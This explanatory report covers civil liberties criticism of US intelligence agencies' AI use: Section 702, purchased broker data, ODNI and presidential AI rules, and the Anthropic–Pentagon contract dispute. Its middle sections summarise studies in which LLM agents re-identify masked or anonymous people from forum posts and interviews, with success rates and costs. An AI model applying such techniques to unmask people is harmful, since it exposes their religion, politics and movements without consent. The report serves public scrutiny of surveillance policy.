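# Civil liberties criticism of the US intelligence agencies' use of AI under the Director of National Intelligence

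## The intelligence agencies, their rules on personal data, and their critics

The US intelligence community consists of 18 government bodies. They hold very large stores of personal data, some of it about Americans, and use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, sort and draw inferences from it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues rules for all of them. Civil liberties organisations object that those rules leave the important decisions to the agencies that want the data.

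Only ODNI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) are outside any department. The other 16 members are in six departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Nine belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The intelligence branch of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, matters a good deal in this dispute because the FBI also investigates crimes inside the United States.

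### What ODNI controls and what it leaves to the agencies

Before ODNI existed, a single official ran the CIA, managed the rest of the intelligence community and advised the president. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 recommended a separate manager who would not run the CIA and who could oversee the agencies' budget and get them to share information. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025) lists the director's main powers, which are to allot the national intelligence budget (the request for fiscal 2026 was $81.9 billion), direct collection and analysis, and set standards for analysts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2023) notes that the director can also set uniform security and information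 technology standards.

ODNI makes policy mostly through numbered directives. Its public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes one each on Americans' data, civil liberties and AI, and carries a notice that the community's policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction." A directive states a general duty, which each agency carries out under its own procedures. The attorney general must approve the procedures for data about Americans, but they differ between agencies, so two agencies can hold similar data under different rules.

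It was unclear from the start how much authority the director had. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence* reported that many observers saw the agencies as a "loose confederation." The office has also shrunk. It announced staff cuts of more than 40 percent in August 2025, and in June 2026 President Trump told the acting director, William Pulte, to cut it significantly further, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A smaller ODNI has fewer people to check what the agencies do with its directives. In October the current director, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

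### How an American's messages reach an intelligence database

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, is one of the two most important legal authorities here. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person.

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how surveillance under Section 702 is approved and carried out. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that covers how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges, reviews the certification and can approve collection for up to a year.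 The government then directs companies to hand over the communications of particular targets, which the court has no part in choosing. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under an approval the court gave in March.

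The government may not target a US person under Section 702. The term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of American members. But foreign targets exchange messages with Americans. Suppose a nurse in Ohio emails her cousin in Istanbul about their grandmother's health, her own debts and a protest she attended. The NSA is targeting the cousin's email address because he works for a shipping firm it suspects of moving weapons parts. When it collects his messages, it also collects hers, although nobody suspected her of anything and no judge considered her case.

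Incidental collection occurs when an agency gathers an American's communications because she was in contact with a foreign target. The word "incidental" refers to the aim of the collection, not its amount. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center points out in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it holds.

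A query is a search of data that an agency already holds. An FBI agent who types in the nurse's name or email address is running a US person query. The agent does not need a warrant, but since Congress tightened the rules in 2024, the agent must have a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or attorney, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, the FBI may no longer search this data purely for evidence of a crime.

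The second authority, Executive Order 12333, governs most intelligence collection outside the surveillance statute. It is broader and much less visible. Section 702 collection starts from a specific target and an identifier such as a phone number, while the executive order lets agencies collect in bulk overseas without a target. Patel's example is SOMALGET, an NSA program that recorded virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The recordings would have included American tourists' mobile calls home.

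Agencies do have rules for Americans' data that they pick up this way. They generally delete unreviewed material after five years, replace Americans' names in reports with a phrase such as "a U.S. person" (intelligence officers call this masking), and limit the purposes of searches. But the executive branch writes these rules and supervises compliance with them, with no court involved. The specific rules that bind an FBI agent searching for an American in Section 702 data do not apply when the agent searches data collected under the executive order.

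### Why the civilian AI rules stop short

Civilian agencies that use AI to make decisions about people must follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's March 2024 rules required agencies to disclose their uses of AI, manage the risks, notify people and give them a chance to challenge decisions. In April 2025, OMB replaced them with a new memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which still requires agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI." Agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year and disclose any waivers, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. People can still appeal an AI-enabled decision, but agencies no longer have to notify those it harms, according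 to a comparison by another law firm, Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). This weakens the right to appeal, because people may not know there is a decision to challenge.

None of this applies to national security systems, the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence or military work. One reason is that a public inventory of intelligence tools would also inform foreign governments, and another is that the government has long run these systems under separate rules. An exemption from civilian rules need not mean weaker protection. In cybersecurity, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, from June 2026, sets requirements that equal or exceed the civilian ones. For AI, the separate rules were in a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which President Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026. OMB's companion memorandum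 on buying AI also excludes national security purchases, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

Without a full public inventory, outsiders learn about the agencies' AI from scattered official statements. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has described its Maven program, which uses computer vision to pick out objects in satellite and drone imagery. CIA officials have talked about Osiris, a tool that summarises unclassified material for analysts. The FBI uses face recognition, and Laperruque (2024), testifying to Congress for the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that the FBI sets its system to return possible matches every time, however unreliable. There is no comparable public account of whether agencies run large language models (LLMs), AI that can read and answer questions about ordinary text, on Section 702 data. If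 the surveillance court has considered the matter, its analysis is still classified.

In place of the civilian rules, five kinds of overseer keep watch on the agencies:

- Civil liberties officers inside the agencies review programs and advise on them.
- Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies and report to Congress.
- The surveillance court approves Section 702 procedures and can order the government to fix violations, but it does not supervise Executive Order 12333.
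- The intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress receive classified reports and write the surveillance laws.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five seats, reviews counterterrorism programs and publishes what it can.

Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union have little confidence in the internal offices on their own. In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, they argue that agency leaders too often sideline civil liberties staff, and that determined agency lawyers can interpret a safeguard away if nobody outside the agency is checking.

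### The critics and their four complaints

Five organisations make most of the arguments in this dispute. The Brennan Center is a law and policy institute at New York University. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates and lobbies on constitutional rights generally. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology concentrate on technology. EFF opposes any use of generative AI for mass surveillance, while Laperruque told Congress that AI can help national security if independent experts test it and trained staff check its results. Despite these differences, the five organisations share four complaints.

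The oldest criticism is that the government gathers Americans' data without a warrant. Hamadanchy (2026), testifying for the ACLU, cited the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's finding that the FBI ran close to five million US person queries from 2019 to 2022, and that these produced very little of value. The subjects of improper searches over the years have included members of Congress, journalists, and people protesting the murder of George Floyd. The criticism extends to data that agencies buy from brokers, which is the subject of *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026).

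AI adds another problem because it can infer private facts about people at scale. Guariglia (2026), testifying for EFF, gave the example of an LLM that works out which mosque a person belongs to from visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts, and the location of the person's phone during services. An investigator could always have done this for one suspect, but it took a lot of work, and Guariglia argues that much of people's privacy depended on that difficulty.

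Patel goes further, arguing that LLMs undermine the rules themselves. The query rules apply when somebody enters an American's identifier. An LLM searches by meaning, so an analyst could ask who in a set of messages had been organising protests, and the answer could include an American whose name nobody had typed. It might also work out whom a masked report is about without anyone asking to unmask the name, leaving no obvious record. Agencies can keep material beyond the five-year limit if a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose, and a model could draft such justifications faster than any official could read them properly.

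Patel bases this argument on how the technology works and does not cite a case in which an intelligence agency has done any of these things. An agency could also design its software to treat such a question as a query. Still, Patel identifies a specific gap, and outsiders cannot check whether the agencies have closed it.

AI systems also make errors, which the person affected usually cannot contest. LLMs sometimes generate confident-sounding falsehoods, and ODNI's own standards require analysts to show where each claim in a finished report came from, which is hard for model-generated text. Wrong predictions are even harder to identify. If a model flags somebody as a threat and no attack follows, Patel notes, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. The person flagged may never find out. Patel and Toomey describe notice as the exception in national security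 cases, and classification makes it hard to get such a case into court.

The last complaint is secrecy, which makes the other three harder to assess. Vendors treat their training data as proprietary and the government classifies how it uses the models, so mistakes in either can stay hidden. In 2026, Hamadanchy urged Congress to ask how agencies use AI together with Section 702 before renewing the law.

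### The agencies' answer

The agencies' first argument for AI is that they collect far more than their analysts can read. In 2019, ODNI published a strategy, the AIM Initiative, that presented machine assistance as the way to keep up. Critics partly concede the point, and Patel accepts that using a model to read intercepted messages could prove valuable to the NSA.

The agencies also say that existing law binds them whatever tool an analyst uses, so the limits on targeting, retention and searching still apply when software does the reading. ODNI describes the oversight of its surveillance powers as "rigorous and multi-layered." It can point to a 94 percent drop in FBI queries about US persons, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. Critics do not always acknowledge the size of this drop. Hamadanchy's testimony in June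 2026 used the 2023 figure of more than 57,000, although ODNI had published the 2025 figure in April.

But the statistic counts searches that use an American's identifier. If an LLM can find the nurse in Ohio without an identifier, and the agency does not log the search as a US person query, the count could stay low while the agencies read more of Americans' messages.

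## Data bought from brokers and ODNI's 2023 declassified report

The rules on searching Section 702 data do not apply to data that an agency buys. Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, website visits and spending, and intelligence agencies are among the buyers. Officials call this material commercially available information (CAI).

Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence under President Biden, asked a panel of outside advisers to examine the intelligence agencies' purchases of data from brokers. They finished a classified report on January 27, 2022. ODNI released a redacted version in June 2023, after Senator Ron Wyden pressed for its release and EPIC filed a records request.

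### What the panel found

The agencies did not know how much data they were buying. An attempt to list it in early 2021 had produced incomplete and unreliable answers, so the panel worked from samples. The data is hard to track partly because it can reach an agency without a purchase order, for example through a police force, a foreign government or a contractor who uses it to provide some other service.

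The panel found contracts and proposals on a public procurement website. Some raise few privacy concerns, such as one from the Treasury for a banking directory. Others involve personal information. The FBI had a contract with ZeroFox for social media alerts, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sought social media reports on people applying for security clearances.

The DIA also paid another agency to buy location data on its behalf from smartphones around the world. It told Congress in January 2021 that it moved the American records into a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and senior leaders. It had given permission five times in two and a half years. An agency can evidently hold such data under tight limits, but the panel found that practice varied widely between agencies.

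Press reports describe larger purchases by the military. Patel cites a report that Special Operations Command, which is outside the intelligence community, bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches reportedly bought access to an internet traffic database that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories.

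The panel's other main finding was that agencies can now buy information they once could get only by targeting a particular person. Decades ago, people could keep their number out of the phone book. Brokers now have intimate information about nearly everyone, and few people can avoid it. The panel warned that an agency could use phone records to identify everyone who attended a protest. Removing names from the data offers little protection. New York Times journalists obtained 50 billion location points from 12 million phones, started identifying people within minutes, and followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone.

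Yet the agencies' rules classed such data as "publicly available", the same category as a newspaper, because anyone could buy it. Under CIA and Defense Department rules, staff should prefer the least intrusive method of collection, and the CIA ranks public information among the least intrusive. An officer could therefore treat buying location data on a whole city as less intrusive than tracking one suspect. The panel concluded that the rules effectively encouraged agencies to buy data.

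The panel had no doubt that purchased data was useful. NSA analysts had combined it with intercepted communications to find 49 more internet addresses connected to a hacking operation. Homeland Security analysts had searched a database of academic papers and found foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their home country's military. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* also cites commercial satellite images that helped the United States warn its allies before Russia invaded Ukraine. None of these successes required buying Americans' phone locations, the kind of purchase critics object to most. The panel did suggest that agencies could protect Americans by using location data to check that a Section 702 target is really abroad.

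It made three recommendations:

1. Agencies should keep a running catalogue of what they acquire, using contracts, audits of their data systems and the sources that analysts cite.
2. They should adopt standards for buying data. Before a purchase, staff should establish what problem the data would solve and whether the vendor is reliable. Afterwards they should audit how people use the data and reconsider contracts before renewing them.
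3. They should write more precise guidance on sensitive data, with extra care for bulk files, Americans' information and records that someone could easily trace to a person.

According to ODNI, the head of every intelligence agency accepted all three.

### Why agencies say they need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches somebody's private property or information. Courts traditionally held that people lost this protection for records they had given to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend that principle to phone location records, so the police needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's movements.

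The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police served Google with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. On June 29, 2026, the court held by six votes to three that taking a user's location history from Google was a search, even though the history covered only a limited time.

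Agencies say these decisions restrict only what the government can force a company to disclose, and that companies sell data voluntarily. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy data. The panel took no position on the law but listed arguments that could support this view, including that a broker may be entitled to consent to the sale of records it owns and that intelligence work may fall under a special exception to the warrant rule.

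Critics reply that how the government gets the data makes no difference to the person whose movements it can see. Patel argues that agencies are sidestepping the warrant requirement and that purchases now give them bulk records on a far greater scale than the NSA's old phone records program, which Congress first restricted and then ended.

Both the agencies and their critics can cite *Chatrie*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes a passage in which the court located the intrusion in the moment when police "demand[ed] the information", so the agencies can argue that a sale involves no compulsion. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's statement that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing private information that companies can then freely pass to the government. That makes it harder for agencies to argue that app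 users have given up their privacy. *Chatrie* concerned a police demand, so a court would have to decide in another case whether the lack of compulsion in a sale matters.

Congress could settle the question sooner by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. Similar legislation, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending when Patel wrote in July 2026.

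### How ODNI's framework works in practice

ODNI responded to the panel with a policy framework in May 2024. Haines later reissued it as a formal memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, which replaced the original text. The memorandum sets general principles for all purchased data and stricter requirements for "sensitive CAI".

Data counts as sensitive if an agency pays for it, or gets free what would normally cost money, and expects it to contain any of the following:

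- a "substantial" volume of personally identifiable information about US persons;
- more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of data about matters such as specific US persons' religion, politics, health or finances;
- more than a de minimis volume of data on sensitive activities, such as records that establish someone's "pattern of life" over an extended period or reveal that they joined a protest.

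The framework exempts published works, public records and small samples that an agency examines before buying. It also exempts data for research and development, if the agency notifies ODNI and a review board oversees the work. An agency might be able to use the research exemption to train an AI model on purchased data.

Before buying sensitive data, an agency must identify a mission need, confirm its legal authority, and assess the risks to privacy and security. It must try to find out where the data came from, and consider whether filtered or masked data would still meet the need. It may go ahead if the likely value outweighs the risks it cannot reduce. The head of the agency approves the purchase or delegates the decision in writing to another senior official. In an emergency, the agency can buy the data first and do the analysis promptly afterwards.

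The agency then decides whether the data needs enhanced safeguards and, if so, must adopt at least one. The memorandum's suggestions include restricting access, auditing searches, masking names, deleting irrelevant information about Americans, requiring a senior official to approve certain searches, and "additional protective measures or training."

Suppose two agencies consider the same file, which contains the locations of 60,000 phones in Cleveland over one long weekend. Each phone has an advertising number in place of a name. One belongs to the nurse in Ohio, and it spends every night at her house, two days at a hospital and Saturday afternoon at a protest. The two agencies could reasonably reach different answers at every stage:

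| Decision | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Is this personally identifiable information? | Yes. Property records show who lives where each phone spends the night. | No. The memorandum's example is location data over "an extended period", and this is a weekend. |
| Is the volume substantial? | Yes, because 60,000 people are in the file. | No, because it is a tiny part of what the broker sells. |
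| Does it show sensitive activities? | Yes. It reveals who went to a protest. | No. Sensitive activities must also extend over a long period. |
| Does the value outweigh the risk? | Only if the broker first removes homes and hospitals. | Yes, as the file stands. |
| Which safeguards apply? | A senior official must approve searches likely to return many Americans. | Analysts take an extra training course. |

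If the second agency answers no to the first three questions, it doesn't have to answer the last two. It must still follow the general principles and its own rules on Americans' data, but not the additional approval process.

ODNI intended some of this variation, since the memorandum gives agencies "flexibility to experiment" according to their missions. Agencies must report each year to a team at ODNI, and an agency that treats data as non-sensitive must explain why if it knows that another agency decided otherwise. But the memorandum does not give the team power to overturn the decision. ODNI must also publish a report every two years, and the first was due in May 2026 if the period is counted from the original framework.

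Patel's objection that the framework does not even name location data as sensitive is a little too harsh on the reissued version. Its appendix counts long-term location records from an American's phone as personal information if someone could link them to the owner. But the agency still decides what is long-term and what is substantial. The emphasis on long-term records also looks dated after *Chatrie*, in which the court protected even a short record of someone's movements against a police demand.

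### What LLMs add to purchased data

Agencies could combine purchased datasets long before LLMs. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool from the software company Palantir to link government and commercial records. Such tools generally match records that share a name or phone number. Patel argues that LLMs can connect records with no shared identifier by using what people wrote and how they wrote it.

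*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers gave the agent web search and a description of each person with the identifying details removed. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers caution that these profiles were much easier to identify than most.

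Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues is closer to an intelligence agency's situation because it matched profiles between two databases without searching the web. With the system set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. The technique works far better on people who have revealed a lot about themselves, and the figure was only 2.8 percent when the researchers tried to connect the same people's activity in different Reddit film forums.

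LLMs can also read raw, uncategorized text. Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 that mentioned published work and traced six to specific publications, at less than 50 cents and about four minutes per attempt. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, including those with non-scientists, and found verifiable identifications for 53, or about 4 percent. That rate is too low to reliably find a particular person, but it would identify many people in a large enough archive.

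Masking, one of the safeguards ODNI suggests, may not prevent this. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interview transcripts from public information about real people. After they masked identifying terms, at least one of the AI systems they tested could still identify the subject in 85.3 percent of a sample. These results apply mainly to purchased social media posts and similar material, because location records with no text attached pose a different problem.

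Patel's concern about searches by meaning applies to purchased data too, since an analyst could ask who in a file holds "unAmerican" views. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) provides some evidence that models can make such inferences. GPT-4's first guess about traits such as age, location and income was right 85.5 percent of the time across 520 Reddit profiles.

Political affiliation was harder to infer. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats using only their posts on non-political subjects. It scored 0.685 for users of a debating site and 0.799 for Reddit users, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfection 1. That would mislabel very roughly three in ten people on the debating site and two in ten on Reddit, where the researchers had chosen committed partisans. GPT-4o dates from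 2024, and a current model might do better.

Even a much more accurate model would make many mistakes when searching for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a file of 100,000 are planning to join a protest, and a model classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It finds 900 of the 1,000 but also flags 9,900 people who have no such plans, so more than nine in ten names on the analyst's list are wrong.

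*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs on reasoning questions that they were unlikely to have seen in training. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 and 60 percent, while people overestimated theirs by about 4 percent. When people saw a model's answer, their own answers improved by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their overconfidence at least doubled. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. The effect on people is more worrying for intelligence work than the models' own overconfidence, because agencies rely on human review to catch a model's errors.

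Patel again cites no case of an intelligence agency doing this, but points out that ODNI's framework does not consider how LLMs affect its safeguards. One of the optional safeguards would suit LLMs well, because it requires a senior official to approve any search "reasonably likely to return a substantial volume of U.S. person information". It would cover a search for protesters that the Section 702 query rules might miss, but an agency can choose a different safeguard. The rescinded 2024 AI memorandum also covered AI used on purchased data.

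### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 bulk commercial data became an issue in a public dispute over a military contract. Anthropic had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military had begun using Claude on classified systems. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for any lawful use, but Anthropic refused.

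Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law was inadequate because it already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that the contract needed no extra restriction because law and Pentagon policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans.

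Both statements can be true if "surveillance" excludes purchases, which is how the Pentagon understands the term, according to Patel. On that reading, a model could analyse purchased location records for millions of Americans without breaking the prohibition. The definition matters for intelligence as well as military operations, since the NSA and the DIA are part of the Defense Department. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI has said that its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but such a ban protects purchased data only if the contract defines surveillance to include it.

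The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued designations under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat its continued reliance on Claude as a national security risk.

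Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would lift the remaining designation, but agencies could still buy Americans' data and analyse it with another company's model.

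## ODNI's AI ethics framework and the rules that followed it

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over limits in a private contract, but the government also has its own rules for AI in intelligence work. ODNI published voluntary ethics principles in July 2020. President Biden imposed binding rules in October 2024, and ODNI issued a directive based on those rules in January 2025. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded Biden's rules and ordered officials to write new ones.

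### The voluntary principles of 2020

ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* lists six commitments for agencies: to obey the law and act with integrity, to be transparent and accountable, to be objective and equitable, to apply human judgment, to keep their systems secure, and to draw on outside science. Some of these are heavily qualified. For example, agencies promise the public "appropriate transparency" only as far as security and the rules on releasing information allow.

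A longer companion document, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists mostly of questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. They cover ten areas, including:

- **Purpose:** Could a method without AI achieve the same goal at lower risk?
- **Human judgment:** At what points must a person take part in the decision?
- **Bias:** How much bias, and of what kind, is the agency willing to accept?
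- **Stewardship:** Who investigates complaints about the system, and can they stop its use?

A team that answered these questions honestly would catch many problems, but it could go ahead with the project whatever its answers were. Nobody has to approve or publish the answers, and none of the questions is about notifying the people a system affects.

ODNI intended the framework to be flexible. "The framework isn't a checklist," Ben Huebner, then head of ODNI's civil liberties office, told reporters, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). He called it a tool that gave agencies a consistent approach. In FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*, he also argued that nobody has a stronger reason than the intelligence agencies to get AI right, because policymakers must be able to understand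 and judge its results. That is a good reason for agencies to care about accuracy, but it protects people less well when a system wrongly flags them, because the agency may lose only an analyst's time to a false alarm.

### Biden's binding rules

The 2024 AI memorandum came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned nine uses of AI in national security systems. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to make the final decision on an asylum claim, infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights.

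The word "solely" narrowed the ban. An agency could not use AI to track someone solely because they went to a protest, but the ban did not clearly cover a system that considered the protest along with the person's travel and contacts.

The framework allowed other risky uses on conditions. It presumed a use to be "high impact" if, for instance, AI significantly influenced whether an agency classified someone as a suspected terrorist, and the classification could affect the person's liberty, job or ability to enter the country. Before using such a system, an agency had to:

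- assess whether the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks, and whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives;
- test the system in realistic conditions;
- get an evaluation from someone outside the development team, where practicable;
- check whether the system worked less well for some demographic groups;
- train staff not to rely on it too heavily, and make clear who was accountable for decisions.

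An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year and could renew the waiver. To do so, the officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer also had to consult civil liberties staff or other relevant officials, and report the waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days.

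This gave the chief AI officer conflicting jobs. The officer was responsible for removing barriers to AI in the agency, decided on waivers, and could also serve as the independent evaluator of a system that someone else in the agency had built.

Agencies had to send the national security adviser a list of their high-impact systems every year. The public was to receive only a yearly count of waivers, some reports from oversight officials, and any categories of banned or high-impact AI that agencies added to the framework's lists. Agencies had until April 2025 to start the minimum practices, so the requirement lasted little more than a year.

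### ODNI's directive and its 2025 amendment

Haines signed ICD 505 on January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. The original text, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, created the post of chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and required each agency to appoint its own. Once ODNI sets up a central registry, agencies must enter every AI model in it. They must also audit their systems, keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance, and give staff a way to report misuse. When an agency passes on data that AI produced or substantially influenced, it must normally tell the recipient.

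The directive also made the voluntary 2020 documents mandatory in a limited sense. Each agency must adopt civil liberties safeguards that include "adherence" to ODNI's ethics guidance. But that guidance is a list of questions, so an agency can arguably adhere to it just by answering them.

A more promising provision requires the community's chief AI officer to write additional guidance for any AI that analyses information about US persons or might produce such information. That guidance could address Patel's concern that an LLM might identify an American no one had searched for by name. However, the directive does not set a deadline for the guidance or require ODNI to publish it.

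Agencies can still grant themselves waivers from the minimum practices. They must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer, normally within three days, and ODNI's civil liberties officer can then see it. The directive gives neither official the power to cancel a waiver.

ODNI later amended the directive to reflect Trump's January 2025 orders ending federal diversity programs. The new version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the duties to protect privacy and civil liberties. It removes the intelligence community's diversity chief, one of the officials responsible for checking that agencies followed the rules. The chief was supposed to make sure that AI complied with anti-discrimination law and help reduce unintended bias.

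### Trump's replacement

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt AI faster. Its section on accountability prohibits them from using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." Agencies must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and agency heads are responsible for compliance. These duties largely restate existing law and do not settle disputes over what it allows, such as whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location data.

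NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 AI memorandum "and associated guidance". It directed OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a government body concerned mainly with the cybersecurity of those systems, to write a new governance policy by September 3, 2026.

The new policy could give people more protection than Biden's rules did. NSPM-11 calls for it to follow the civilian AI rules as closely as appropriate, and those rules let people appeal an AI-enabled decision. Biden's framework offered appeals only to federal personnel. But the officials writing the policy decide what is appropriate for intelligence work, and they could easily decide against including appeals.

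Neither OMB nor the committee appears to have published the policy by early December, three months after the deadline. They may be late, or they may have issued it without making it public. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules could remain secret even if the policy is published.

The rescission makes it unclear how much of ICD 505 still applies. The directive rests on statutes and Executive Order 12333, so it probably survives without the 2024 memorandum. But it requires agencies to follow risk practices "established in" that memorandum and its framework. Lawyers at some agencies could conclude that the practices still apply because ODNI wrote them into its own directive, while others could treat them as "associated guidance" that Trump has withdrawn. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies after the new governance policy comes out, but that leaves the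 question open until then.

The 2020 principles probably remain in effect too, since they predate the 2024 memorandum. After the rescission, ODNI still listed them on its AI ethics page, along with interim guidance on foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems such as LLMs. This is weak evidence, because the page also still listed Biden's framework.

### Whether the old rules held agencies back

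The administration argues in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the 2024 memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet also calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". It does not name a system that Biden's rules delayed. Some delay is plausible, because assessments and independent evaluations take time and the rules applied to systems already in use as well as new ones. But many of the practices checked whether a system worked, and NSPM-11 itself requires rigorous testing.

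EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 contains no list of banned uses, no category of high-impact AI and no minimum practices. This is correct, but EPIC does not mention that NSPM-11 orders officials to write a governance policy. If that policy is as detailed as Biden's framework, much of EPIC's objection will no longer apply.

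EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the Constitution and privacy rules also protect many noncitizens. A presidential memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights, and the intelligence rules on US persons still cover lawful permanent residents. But the wording could cause harm if agencies copy it into their new policies.

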